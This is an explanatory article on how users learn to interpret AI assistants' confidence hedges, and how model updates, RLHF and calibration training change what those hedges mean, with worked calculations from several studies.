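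$$\log\left(\frac{v}{1-v}\right) = b + w\,\log\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust. When the AI states 50% confidence, the last term is zero, so the user's expectation depends only on $b$. Raising $b$ makes her expect more of every answer, whatever its stated confidence.

The other parameter, $w$, is confidence sensitivity. A user with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes every score at face value. If $w$ is 0, she ignores the scores. If it is above 1, she treats differences between scores as larger than stated, and if it is negative, she trusts the AI less when it is more confident. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedges were random, so the correct $w$ would have been 0.

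The model's estimates for the average participant at the start were $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$. With these values, she took a stated 90% almost literally, as 89%, but gave less confident answers more credit than stated, taking 50% to mean about 65% and 10% to mean 29%.

After each trial the user learns whether the AI was right ($g = 1$) or wrong ($g = 0$). The difference between this result and what she expected is the prediction error, $\delta = g - v$. Both parameters then move in proportion to it:

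$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t\,\log\left(\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}\right)$$

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe Pavlovian conditioning. The learning rates, $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$, set how far each parameter moves. The parameters move further when a result is more surprising, and barely move when the user fully expected it. Since each update starts from the current values, earlier answers gradually lose influence as new ones arrive.

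Baseline trust rises whenever the AI is right and falls whenever it is wrong. Changes in confidence sensitivity depend on both whether the AI is right and how confident it said it was. Sensitivity rises after a right answer at 90% confidence or a wrong answer at 10%, because both suggest that stated confidence tracks accuracy. It falls after a wrong answer at 90% or a right answer at 10%, and doesn't change after an answer at 50%.

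Suppose the overconfident AI gives the average newcomer an answer at 90% confidence. She expects an 89% chance that it is right, so if it is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. Li and Steyvers estimated that after a wrong answer from this AI, people's learning rate was 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for confidence sensitivity. Her baseline trust therefore drops from 0.60 to 0.19 and her sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI states 90%, she expects it to be right 82% of the time, and when it states 50%, she expects 55% instead of 65%. If the answer had been right, her expectation at 90% would have risen only three points, to 92%.

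In this model, a single confident mistake lowers the user's trust in the AI's hesitant answers as well as its confident ones, because $b$ applies to every answer.

### What participants had learned by the end

The group averages changed as follows over the 50 trials. The last column, calculated from the final $b$, is the accuracy participants would expect after the last trial from an answer with 50% stated confidence.

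| AI | $b$ at start | $b$ at end | $w$ at end | A stated 50% now means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 57% |
| Overconfident | 0.62 | −1.9 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 13% |
| Underconfident | 0.57 | 2.5 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 92% |
| Reversed | 0.60 | 0.45 | −1.2 | 61% |

After less than ten minutes, users of the overconfident AI took "50%" to mean that the answer was almost certainly wrong, while users of the underconfident AI took it to mean that the answer was almost certainly right. Both groups were right about the AI they had used. They had also become about equally sensitive to differences in confidence, and differed almost entirely in baseline trust.

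The average results suggest that participants corrected slightly too little for the AI's bias in both directions. A user thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong when the stated confidence $c$ makes $b + w\log(c/(1-c))$ equal zero. With the average values and a $w$ of 2.8, that happens at about 66% for the overconfident AI and 29% for the underconfident one, while the best cut-offs were 75% and 25%. Individual participants differed a good deal from these averages.

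The model matched participants' individual judgements on 75% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. It describes how groups improved well, but it predicts less accurately what one person will do with the next answer.

### Which answers people learned most from

Li and Steyvers allowed each parameter to have one learning rate for right answers and another for wrong ones. The rates turned out to be very unequal:

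| AI | $b$, after a right answer | $b$, after a wrong answer | $w$, after a right answer | $w$, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

With the overconfident AI, people cut their baseline trust sharply after mistakes but hardly changed their confidence sensitivity. This was sensible because the AI's scores, though too high, still tended to be higher when its answers were right. A user who concluded from its confident mistakes that the scores were meaningless would have ignored the only useful information she had. The pattern was reversed with the underconfident AI, where people raised their baseline trust most when an answer turned out right despite a low score.

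Li and Steyvers conclude that people give priority to the most informative feedback. The rates are consistent with this, but they are estimates from a model fitted separately to the complete data from each condition. They describe how people's judgements changed, but don't show that anyone had worked out which answers were informative.

Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. In the group with the reversed AI, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Both learners and non-learners in the reversed group initially expected more confidence to mean more accuracy. The learners ended with an average $w$ of −2.15, meaning they had come to expect more confidence to mean less accuracy, while the non-learners ended at 0.01.

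A $w$ of almost zero means that the non-learners had stopped trusting the AI's confidence but had not learned to use it in reverse. The two groups revised their baseline trust at similar rates but differed in how quickly they revised their confidence sensitivity, especially after wrong answers, where the learners' rate was 0.50 and the non-learners' was 0.015.

An assistant is unlikely to be less accurate every time it sounds more certain, but this could happen on particular subjects. It might hedge standard medical advice, which is usually right, but state the title of an obscure article without hedging and get it wrong. Judging by the non-learners, many users would ignore the assistant's hedges on those subjects. This would be safer than believing the hedges, but these users would miss information that a more flexible learner could use.

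### Why learning from a real assistant is harder

Li and Steyvers gave participants an unusually clear signal. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that a perfect learner could judge 97% of answers correctly, with an AUC above 0.99. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who read language models' explanations had an AUC of only about 0.6. With a signal that weak, a user would probably need to see far more than 50 answers to learn how much to trust it.

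She would also see fewer mistakes than the experiment's participants did. Half of the AI's answers to them were wrong, so they saw about 25 errors each. The assistant in the opening case makes about six errors in 50 answers, and only two of those are in answers without "I think".

Participants also got immediate feedback on every answer. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, as it often is with an assistant. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract may discover a mistake in it months later, or never. What users learn also depends on which answers they check. In his pasteurization experiments, Lee found that operators watched automation more often when they distrusted it. If users of assistants do the same, most of their evidence is about answers they already doubt. A user who checks only the "I think" answers will learn that four in ten of them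 are wrong, but she has little chance to learn how often the unhedged answers, which are the ones she relies on, are wrong.

Participants could not check an answer independently before judging it, while a real user can often search the web or draw on what she knows. This should help her learn how reliable the assistant's confidence is if her own knowledge is good, but otherwise she may count a right answer as a mistake and misjudge that reliability.

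The experiment expressed confidence in numbers instead of words, which makes it easier for users to generalise. Someone who finds that answers at 90% are often wrong will also expect less of answers at 80%. Phrases have no such fixed order, so a user who has learned that "I think" is a bad sign may not know how much to trust "it seems likely", and may have to learn each phrase separately from a handful of examples. The equations need a number for $c$, so they could describe learning from phrases only after someone had decided how confident each phrase sounds to each user.

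Each person had a single session of 50 trials, so the results don't show how much they would remember a week later, or whether they would apply what they had learned to a different task. No one's AI changed partway through, as the adviser did in Bansal and colleagues' study of updates. Participants only had to correct a vague first guess about AI, whereas a user whose assistant has just changed has to correct a mapping that months of experience had confirmed, with a baseline trust that might start at −1.9 instead of 0.6. The fitted learning rates aren't enough to predict how long that would take. After a right answer, people revised their baseline trust at a rate of 0.29 with the overconfident AI and 0.51 with the underconfident one, and someone who switched from one to the other might learn at either rate or at a different one.

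## How model updates change hedging

The AI in Li and Steyvers's experiment expressed confidence in the same way from the first trial to the last. A real assistant's hedging can change with any update, in three ways. The assistant may hedge more or less often, it may be right more or less often when it uses a particular phrase, or it may express doubt in a different form. In the opening case it stopped hedging altogether. Smaller changes are harder to see, as in these three updates to the same assistant:

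| Version | "I think" answers | Of these, right | Plain answers | Of these, right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 60% | 80 | 95% | 88% |
| Hedges more often | 40 | 78% | 60 | 95% | 88% |
| Gives better answers | 20 | 80% | 80 | 95% | 92% |
| Writes "it's not clear" instead | 20 | 60% | 80 | 95% | 88% |

In the second row, the assistant adds "I think" to 20 more answers, 19 of which are right. This makes the phrase a much weaker warning. Some change of this kind is nearly unavoidable when an assistant hedges more or less often. If $h$ is the share of answers with a hedge, $a_h$ the accuracy of those answers and $a_p$ the accuracy of the plain ones, overall accuracy is

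$$A = h\,a_h + (1-h)\,a_p$$

If $h$ changes but $A$ does not, $a_h$ or $a_p$ must change, unless hedged and plain answers were equally accurate to begin with.

In the third row, the assistant has become more accurate on the questions that are hard for it but still hedges on them as it did before. The user sees the same hedges just as often, but an answer hedged with "I think" now has an 80% chance of being right.

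The last row changes only the form of the hedge. This can still matter, because Kim and colleagues found that readers react differently to "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear". An update can also replace verbal hedges with numbers, or make the assistant guess where it used to abstain. Suppose the original assistant had answered "I don't know" to the 20 questions where it now writes "I think". Its plain statements would be right 95% of the time. If an update made it guess at those 20 questions without a hedge, 12 of the guesses would be right, and the accuracy of its plain statements would fall to 88%. Counting hedges would not reveal this change, because there would be none before or after the update.

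### Training on human preferences

Much of a model's hedging is a side effect of training it to give answers that people like, and developers rarely set the amount directly. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people repeatedly pick the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

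Zhou and colleagues traced the overconfidence of 2023's models to RLHF. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's Llama 2, versions without RLHF used more hedges than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), and versions with it used more strengtheners than hedges. To see why, the researchers had an open-source reward model score replies to questions about capital cities, some with phrases such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with a strengthener 0.82, and replies with a hedge −1.86.

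The replies stopped before naming a city, so the scores can't have depended on whether the answer was right. An assistant trained on such scores would be rewarded for dropping its hedges from both correct and incorrect answers.

The human choices used to train the reward model show a much milder preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so people seem to have preferred plain statements to both hedged and bold ones. Some hedged texts may have been rejected because they were worse answers, not because of the hedge.

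This evidence covers one reward model and a few models that are now old. Companies may since have changed how they collect and use preferences, and the size of any penalty on hedging in current training is unknown. But a new batch of preference comparisons or a new reward model could make the assistant sound surer without anyone deciding that it should.

### Training on right answers and on confidence

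Developers now also train models on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics. In the simplest version, the model earns a reward only for right answers. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested how this training affects a model's stated confidence. They had two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), state the probability that their answers were right.

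| Training | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the problems | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Reward for right answers only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Rewarding only right answers made both models more accurate, but afterwards their confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. The smaller model's accuracy of 78.9% and average gap of 21.1 points add up to 100, as they would if it stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. By the usual standards this training was an improvement, but a user who relied on the confidence scores would have lost the little information they had contained.

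The remedy is to reward the confidence as well. Several earlier methods add a term that depends on the stated confidence $p$ and on whether the answer is right ($c = 1$) or wrong ($c = 0$):

$$R = 1 - (p - c)^2$$

If the answer really has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. With a true chance of 70%, a model that states 70% expects 0.79, and one that states 100% expects 0.70. Exaggerating now costs something, whereas a reward for right answers alone is the same whatever confidence the model states.

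CALIBER trains a model to give two confidence estimates, one before it reasons about the problem and one after it has answered. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. If six of eight attempts succeed, the target for the first estimate is 0.75 on all eight, because before reasoning the model can only judge how hard the problem looks. The target for the second is 1 on the six successful attempts and 0 on the other two. Finlay and colleagues had to train the first estimate alone for a while, since otherwise it collapsed to a handful of values. The table shows the second estimate. For the smaller model, the best single-estimate method they compared had an ECE of 0.059, about twice CALIBER's.

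One rival method brought the larger model's ECE down to 0.023, practically the same as CALIBER's, but its AUC was only 0.508.

The improvement also varied with the subject. The smaller model's ECE was 0.028 on mathematics, the subject of all the training problems. It was 0.082 on trivia, 0.093 on hard science questions, and 0.296 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which the model got only about 5% right. CALIBER still did far better on all three than training that rewarded only right answers. If a company trained an assistant this way, "80%" would become fairly trustworthy in algebra but remain misleading on obscure facts, so two users with different interests could truthfully report opposite experiences of the same update.

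CALIBER trains models to express confidence as numbers, which a chatbot that hedges in words would have to translate into phrases. Other researchers train models to use the phrases directly, based on the average interpretation of each phrase. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) both use this approach. In the second paper, the hedges of a model trained this way were a better guide to its accuracy on one set of factual questions than the numbers given by models asked for one.

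### Changes without retraining

A provider can change an assistant's hedging without changing the model by editing answers before they reach the user. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one method, in which a language model is given a finished answer and a list of hedging words suited to the right level of confidence, then rewrites the answer to match that level while keeping its meaning. Adding this step to an existing assistant could change its hedging entirely while leaving the substance of every answer the same.

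Even rewording a request for confidence can change a model's scores. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, collected answers to 99 trivia questions from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model how likely each answer was to be right, then asked about the same answers in different words with the same meaning. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average. A user who accepts answers at 80% confidence or above would have reversed between 4% and 9% of her decisions.

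The timing of the question made a larger difference for DeepSeek. Its ECE was 0.029 when it stated its confidence together with its answer, but 0.133 when a second request asked about the finished answer. This was mainly because the model became underconfident, with an average confidence of 78% when 91% of its answers were right. Claude's ECE rose less, from 0.048 to 0.075. The models made only nine and eight mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a developer could easily change what an app's confidence scores mean by changing how the app collects them, even if the model stays the same. Meyer and colleagues add that updates to commercial models may also alter calibration, and they limit their results to the versions they tested.

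On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This gives a model a reason to hedge when it is in doubt. The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, which may leave more of the phrasing to the model.

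It is hard to predict from this what users will see, or when. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the new text and that it is still exploring ways to train them on it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters. Any effect on hedging could therefore arrive in a later model, well after the announcement. The effect could also be slight. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

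### What successive models do with their phrases

Few researchers have compared hedging between one version of a model and the next. The most detailed figures come from *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), which tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. It examined whether a model uses each hedging phrase at a particular level of its own confidence, even if people would read the phrase differently. A model that wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain would confuse new users, but they could learn what it meant by the word.

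They estimate a model's own confidence in a sentence by asking the same question again $K$ times and having another language model count how many of the new responses contradict the sentence:

$$\mathrm{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{responses that contradict } s}{K}$$

The marker internal confidence, or MIC, of a phrase is the average of this figure over all $S$ sentences in which the model used the phrase:

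$$\mathrm{MIC} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathrm{conf}(s_i)$$

Suppose a model writes "it is likely that the treaty dates from 1648", and three of ten further responses give another date. The model's confidence in that sentence is then 0.7. If two other sentences with "it is likely" have confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, the phrase's MIC is 0.8.

MIC measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, not how often it is right, so a model that gives the same wrong date every time has a confidence of 1. When Meyer and colleagues asked for three more answers to each question, all three repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight.

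Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash are the closest thing in the study to a model before and after an update:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of MIC between phrases, within a set of questions | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Variation in one phrase's MIC between sets of questions | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Agreement between sets on the order of the phrases (1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.76 |

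The first two rows are coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If a model's phrases had an average MIC of 0.8, a coefficient of 0.22 would mean a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, and 0.08 would mean about 6. The older model's choice of phrase therefore revealed a fair amount about how firmly the model held to its answer, while the newer model's phrases were much closer to interchangeable.

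The second row looks like an improvement because the meaning of each phrase varied less between subjects. This may be partly a by-product of the result in the first row, since phrases that all go with roughly the same confidence have little room to vary.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a spread of 0.08, and GPT-5 had 0.16. Liu and Cohan give a range of 0.17 to 0.29 in their text, which leaves out these three lowest values from their table. Across all 13 models, more accurate models tended to have a smaller spread (correlation −0.61). This fits the Gemini comparison and suggests that the finer distinctions between phrases could fade as models improve, but 13 models is a small sample, and many are different sizes of the same model.

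One possible explanation is that better models are more consistent. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, its confidence will be close to 1 whichever phrase it uses. Liu and Cohan reject a related explanation, that the models' confidence covered too narrow a range, because it usually ran from 0 to 1. But a range depends only on the extremes. A model's confidence could be close to 1 on most sentences and near 0 on a few, and its average would still be similar across phrases.

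Whether a sentence has a hedge at all may matter more to a user than which hedge it has. Liu and Cohan count the absence of a hedge as one of the "phrases". When they left it out, agreement on order for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So the model reliably separated hedged sentences from plain ones, but was much less reliable about which hedge meant more doubt. A rule like "check anything with a hedge" uses the more reliable of these two distinctions.

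Changing the system prompt also narrowed the spread. Liu and Cohan tried a prompt telling the model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty, which earlier work had found to bring hedges closer to how people read them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15, half as large a drop as the one between the two Flash versions. The spread also fell for the other three models they tried, most sharply for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.29 to 0.13. A developer who adds such a prompt to make the assistant's hedges easier for newcomers to read could blur distinctions that experienced users had learned.

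The study can't show how often these models hedge in ordinary use, because its standard prompt told them to include a hedging phrase when uncertain, and no more than one per sentence.

### Counting hedges before and after

In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models could help autistic people interpret social situations. In November 2023, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 short stories with questions, in English and German, about what the characters meant or felt, and ran each test ten times. Two raters scored every answer and noted whether it contained a hedging word such as "maybe".

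| Test and language | Hedged answers, GPT-3.5 | Hedged answers, GPT-4 | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Comprehension, English | 14% | 30% | 56% | 64% |
| Story Comprehension, German | 50% | 27% | 56% | 88% |
| Faux Pas, English | 30% | 36% | 84% | 92% |
| Faux Pas, German | 35% | 42% | 80% | 92% |

On the Story Comprehension Test, the newer model hedged about twice as often in English and about half as often in German, so a bilingual user could have seen opposite changes from the same update. The model's German scores on this test also improved a lot, but better answers don't reliably bring fewer hedges. On the Faux Pas Test, which asks whether someone in a story said something awkward, its scores and its hedging both rose in both languages.

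The Story Comprehension Test had seven questions, so the English increase amounts to only about one more hedged answer per run, and repeating the same questions ten times provides little evidence about other questions. The prompts also included an instruction to commit to the single most likely answer, which probably reduced hedging. Holl-Etten and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 hedged more on the Faux Pas Test because OpenAI wanted its models to be more open about uncertainty, but they did not test this.

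A count of hedges can also mislead because some hedging has little to do with doubt about a particular claim. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, separates markers that tie a claim to its evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without specifying what is uncertain or why. In 75 essays by four recent models, performed hesitancy was twice as dense as in human writing. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because their prompt asked them to "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human authors had no such instruction. If an update removed only this kind of hedge, the assistant would sound much surer, but its users would lose hardly any information.

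## What goes wrong when the old reading meets the new style

After an update, a user keeps reading the assistant's hedges the way she learned to with the old version. In the opening case, she let more errors through because the hedges had disappeared but the answers were no better. Most updates also improve some answers, but that doesn't always make up for the change in wording, as an invented example shows.

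### Two better versions that serve the user worse

Suppose an old assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right. The user checks every hedged answer and accepts every plain one. The developer could release either of two new versions, one that hedges less and one that hedges more. Both get 85 questions right.

| Version | Plain answers | Of these, right | Hedged answers | Of these, right | Errors she accepts | Answers she checks |
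|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 57 | 40 | 23 | 3 | 40 |
| Bolder | 90 | 81 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| More cautious | 30 | 30 | 70 | 55 | 0 | 70 |

With the bolder version, she accepts three times as many errors as before, even though it makes five fewer. She also has 30 fewer answers to check, so the update may feel like an improvement. With the cautious version, she accepts no errors but checks 70 answers instead of 40, and 55 of those are correct. If she got tired of this and stopped checking, she would accept all 15 errors.

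Whether she is worse off depends on how long it takes to fix an error she has accepted. Suppose a check takes one minute and always catches the error, and fixing an accepted error takes $k$ minutes. She then spends $40 + 3k$ minutes checking and fixing with the old version, $10 + 9k$ with the bolder one and 70 with the cautious one. The bolder version takes more of her time than the old one if $k$ is above 5, and the cautious version does if $k$ is below 10. If $k$ is between 5 and 10, she loses time with either update.

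Only some of these losses disappear once she learns the new style. The next table compares her old rule with the best rule for each new version, which might be to check every answer, only hedged answers, or none. Her old rule was best for the old version at all three error costs.

| Cost of an accepted error | Old version | Bolder, old rule | Bolder, best rule | Cautious, old rule | Cautious, best rule |
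|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 49 | 37 | 37 | 70 | 45 |
| 7 minutes | 61 | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| 15 minutes | 85 | 145 | 100 | 70 | 70 |

If each error takes 3 minutes of her time, she loses an extra 21 minutes with the cautious version until she learns that she can accept its hedged answers. After that, she does slightly better than before the update. If each error takes 15 minutes, she loses an extra hour with the bolder version, and she can recover 45 minutes of it by checking every answer.

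At 7 minutes, she can't recover any of the lost time by reading the hedges differently, because checking only the hedged answers is still the best rule for both new versions. She loses time because the hedges have become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, counting ties as half, falls from 0.78 to 0.68 in both new versions. Since the two figures are identical, a developer couldn't tell from AUC alone whether an update exposes users to more errors or gives them more to check.

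### An experiment with a more accurate adviser

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that a more accurate AI can lead to worse results. Workers in the study decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so nobody could get better at the task itself. But Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square, which workers could learn.

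In each round, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or use a "compute" option that always gave the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, workers had to learn when not to trust its advice.

After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, its mistakes stayed within the same kind of object. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the mistakes to a smaller set, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so workers who still distrusted Marvin on all blue squares were safe. A third group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right. Workers did better after the compatible update, but after the incompatible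 one they did worse than if Marvin had never changed.

The payments help explain why. Over the remaining 75 rounds, five extra percentage points of accuracy give about four more right answers, worth 15 cents to a worker who uses them perfectly. Accepting one new mistake costs 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose the harsh penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and if it had been milder, workers might have done better with the more accurate adviser. The experiment is good evidence that an update can do this kind of harm, but it can't show how often real updates do.

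Marvin also never expressed any confidence. Workers judged when it might be wrong by the look of the object, which an update to Marvin could not change. A hedge is part of the model's answer, so an update can change the warning sign that users rely on.

### Measuring and penalising new errors

If the old version gets $N_{\text{old}}$ questions right, and both versions get $N_{\text{both}}$ of them right, the compatibility score from Bansal and colleagues is

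$$C = \frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{old}}}$$

In the invented example, the old version got 80 questions right. If a new version still gets 72 of those right, it scores 0.9, no matter how it answers the other 20.

Researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then again on 5,000 to see whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. The classifiers predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a patient would die in hospital, and whether a borrower would default on a loan. All of them improved, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. This was a drastic increase in training data, though, and updates to a mature product might cause fewer new errors.

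Their remedy is to penalise new errors during training. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, $L$, that is larger when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \, I_{\text{old}} \, L$$

$I_{\text{old}}$ is 1 when the old version's answer was right, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda_c$. If it is 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts double. In their tests, the first increases in the weight made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only a little, but highly compatible updates could be noticeably less accurate.

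The penalty could change how confident the model sounds. Suppose the old version predicted readmission for a certain type of patient, and 70 in every 100 of these patients returned to hospital. With a weight of 1, training counts the 70 correct predictions twice and the 30 wrong ones once. A new version that minimised this loss exactly would put the chance of readmission at 140 out of 170, or 82%, when the true figure is 70%. This result follows from the formula, and a real model would only approximate it. A developer who uses the penalty to protect users from new errors could therefore make the model overconfident.

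Bansal and colleagues also tried penalties for departing from the old version's probabilities, which come closer to preserving its expressed confidence. These penalties gave a worse balance between accuracy and compatibility, because the new version learned to copy probabilities from a less accurate and less well calibrated model.

### Why the score misses the bolder version's problem

The bolder version in the invented example could get a perfect compatibility score, like the update in the opening case. Suppose it keeps all 80 right answers and corrects five of the old version's 17 hedged errors. Of the other 12, six stay hedged and six become plain statements. The user already accepted three plain errors and now accepts these six too, for a total of nine. The score is 1 because no right answer has become wrong. The cautious version could also score 1 while adding hedges to 27 right answers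 that used to be plain.

Bansal and colleagues have another definition, for individual users, which requires an update to stay right wherever the user trusted the old version and it was right. The bolder version meets this definition too, because all 57 right answers that the user trusted are still right.

Like the score, this definition counts answers and leaves out expressed confidence. It also assumes that an update doesn't change which questions the user trusts the AI to answer. That is reasonable for the doctor who trusts a system's advice on elderly patients, since an update doesn't change a patient's age. But a user who relies on hedges decides whether to trust each answer after reading its wording. The bolder version drops the hedges from six wrong answers, so she now trusts them. Neither definition counts these errors because the old version made them too.

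A later measure for language models has the same gap. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) also counts cases where the old and new versions give different wrong answers, on the grounds that a model that can't improve an answer should at least stay consistent with what users expect. If the bolder version repeats the same six wrong answers without their hedges, this measure registers no inconsistency. A score for warnings would have to count how many of the old version's hedged errors the new version either corrects or still hedges, which here would be 11 of 17, or 65%.

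### Whether confidence warns users about newly broken answers

Language model updates break some answers that used to be right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In five updates that all raised average accuracy, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 of the short programming problems in one test set, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those.

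Users are most at risk when an update breaks answers the old version was confident about, because they had learned to accept those answers. Sheng and Lu tested how well low confidence in the old version picked out the broken answers, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. The score was 0.74 to 0.84 on a set of multiple-choice questions, so the old version had been unsure about most of the answers that broke. It was only 0.44 to 0.64 on a second set of programming problems, so someone who had learned to trust the old version's confident code would have had little protection against the broken answers.

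The new version's confidence was a better guide to new errors. Among questions the old version had answered correctly, its score for identifying those the new version got wrong was 0.82 to 0.85 on the same multiple-choice questions and 0.61 to 0.81 on the two sets of programming problems. If an assistant's hedges closely followed its confidence, they would flag many new errors on multiple-choice questions and fewer in code. These figures come from probabilities inside the models, which chatbot users don't see, and each update introduced only 10 to 17 new errors in the smaller programming set.

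### How long an outdated reading might last

The learning equations from Li and Steyvers allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes it would take to correct an outdated reading. The estimate is an extrapolation, because nobody in their experiment switched from one AI to another.

A user with the average baseline trust of people who had used the underconfident AI ($b = 2.5$) expects an answer at 50% confidence to be right 92% of the time. If an update replaced this AI with the overconfident one, a score of 50%, which used to be typical of right answers, would be typical of wrong ones. Because she has learned to accept anything above about 29%, she would at first accept almost every answer and be right only about half the time, compared with 88% with the old AI.

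Each time an answer at 50% confidence turns out wrong, her baseline trust falls by the learning rate times the accuracy she expected. Her confidence sensitivity stays the same. With a learning rate of 0.46, the first error lowers $b$ from 2.5 to 2.07, and she then expects answers at 50% to be right 89% of the time. The table continues the calculation, and repeats it with a rate of 0.14:

| Errors in a row at 50% confidence | Accuracy she expects, rate 0.46 | Accuracy she expects, rate 0.14 |
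|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 84% | 90% |
| 4 | 71% | 88% |
| 6 | 57% | 85% |
| 8 | 45% | 82% |

At the faster rate of 0.46, she needs eight straight errors before she expects answers given at 50% confidence to be wrong more often than right. A newcomer with average baseline trust would need three. But the 0.46 rate comes from people who used the overconfident AI from the start. Those who used the underconfident AI, as she did, had a rate of 0.14 after errors. If that rate still applied after the switch, she would need 25 straight errors.

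Right answers would hardly slow her down. The overconfident AI typically states 88% confidence when it is right, and she already expects those answers to be right, so she learns almost nothing from them. Half of this AI's answers are wrong, so she would see eight errors in about 16 answers. With an assistant that is wrong 15% of the time, eight errors would take more than 50 answers, and she would have to find out about each error.

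A switch in the opposite direction would lead to underreliance. After the overconfident AI, the average user has a $b$ of −1.9 and expects an answer given with 50% confidence to be right only 13% of the time. With the underconfident AI, she would need between six and ten right answers in a row, depending on the learning rate, to expect such an answer to be right more than half the time. Outside the laboratory, she might correct underreliance sooner than overreliance, because users who distrust a right answer check it and learn that it was right, but they may never learn that an answer they accepted was wrong.

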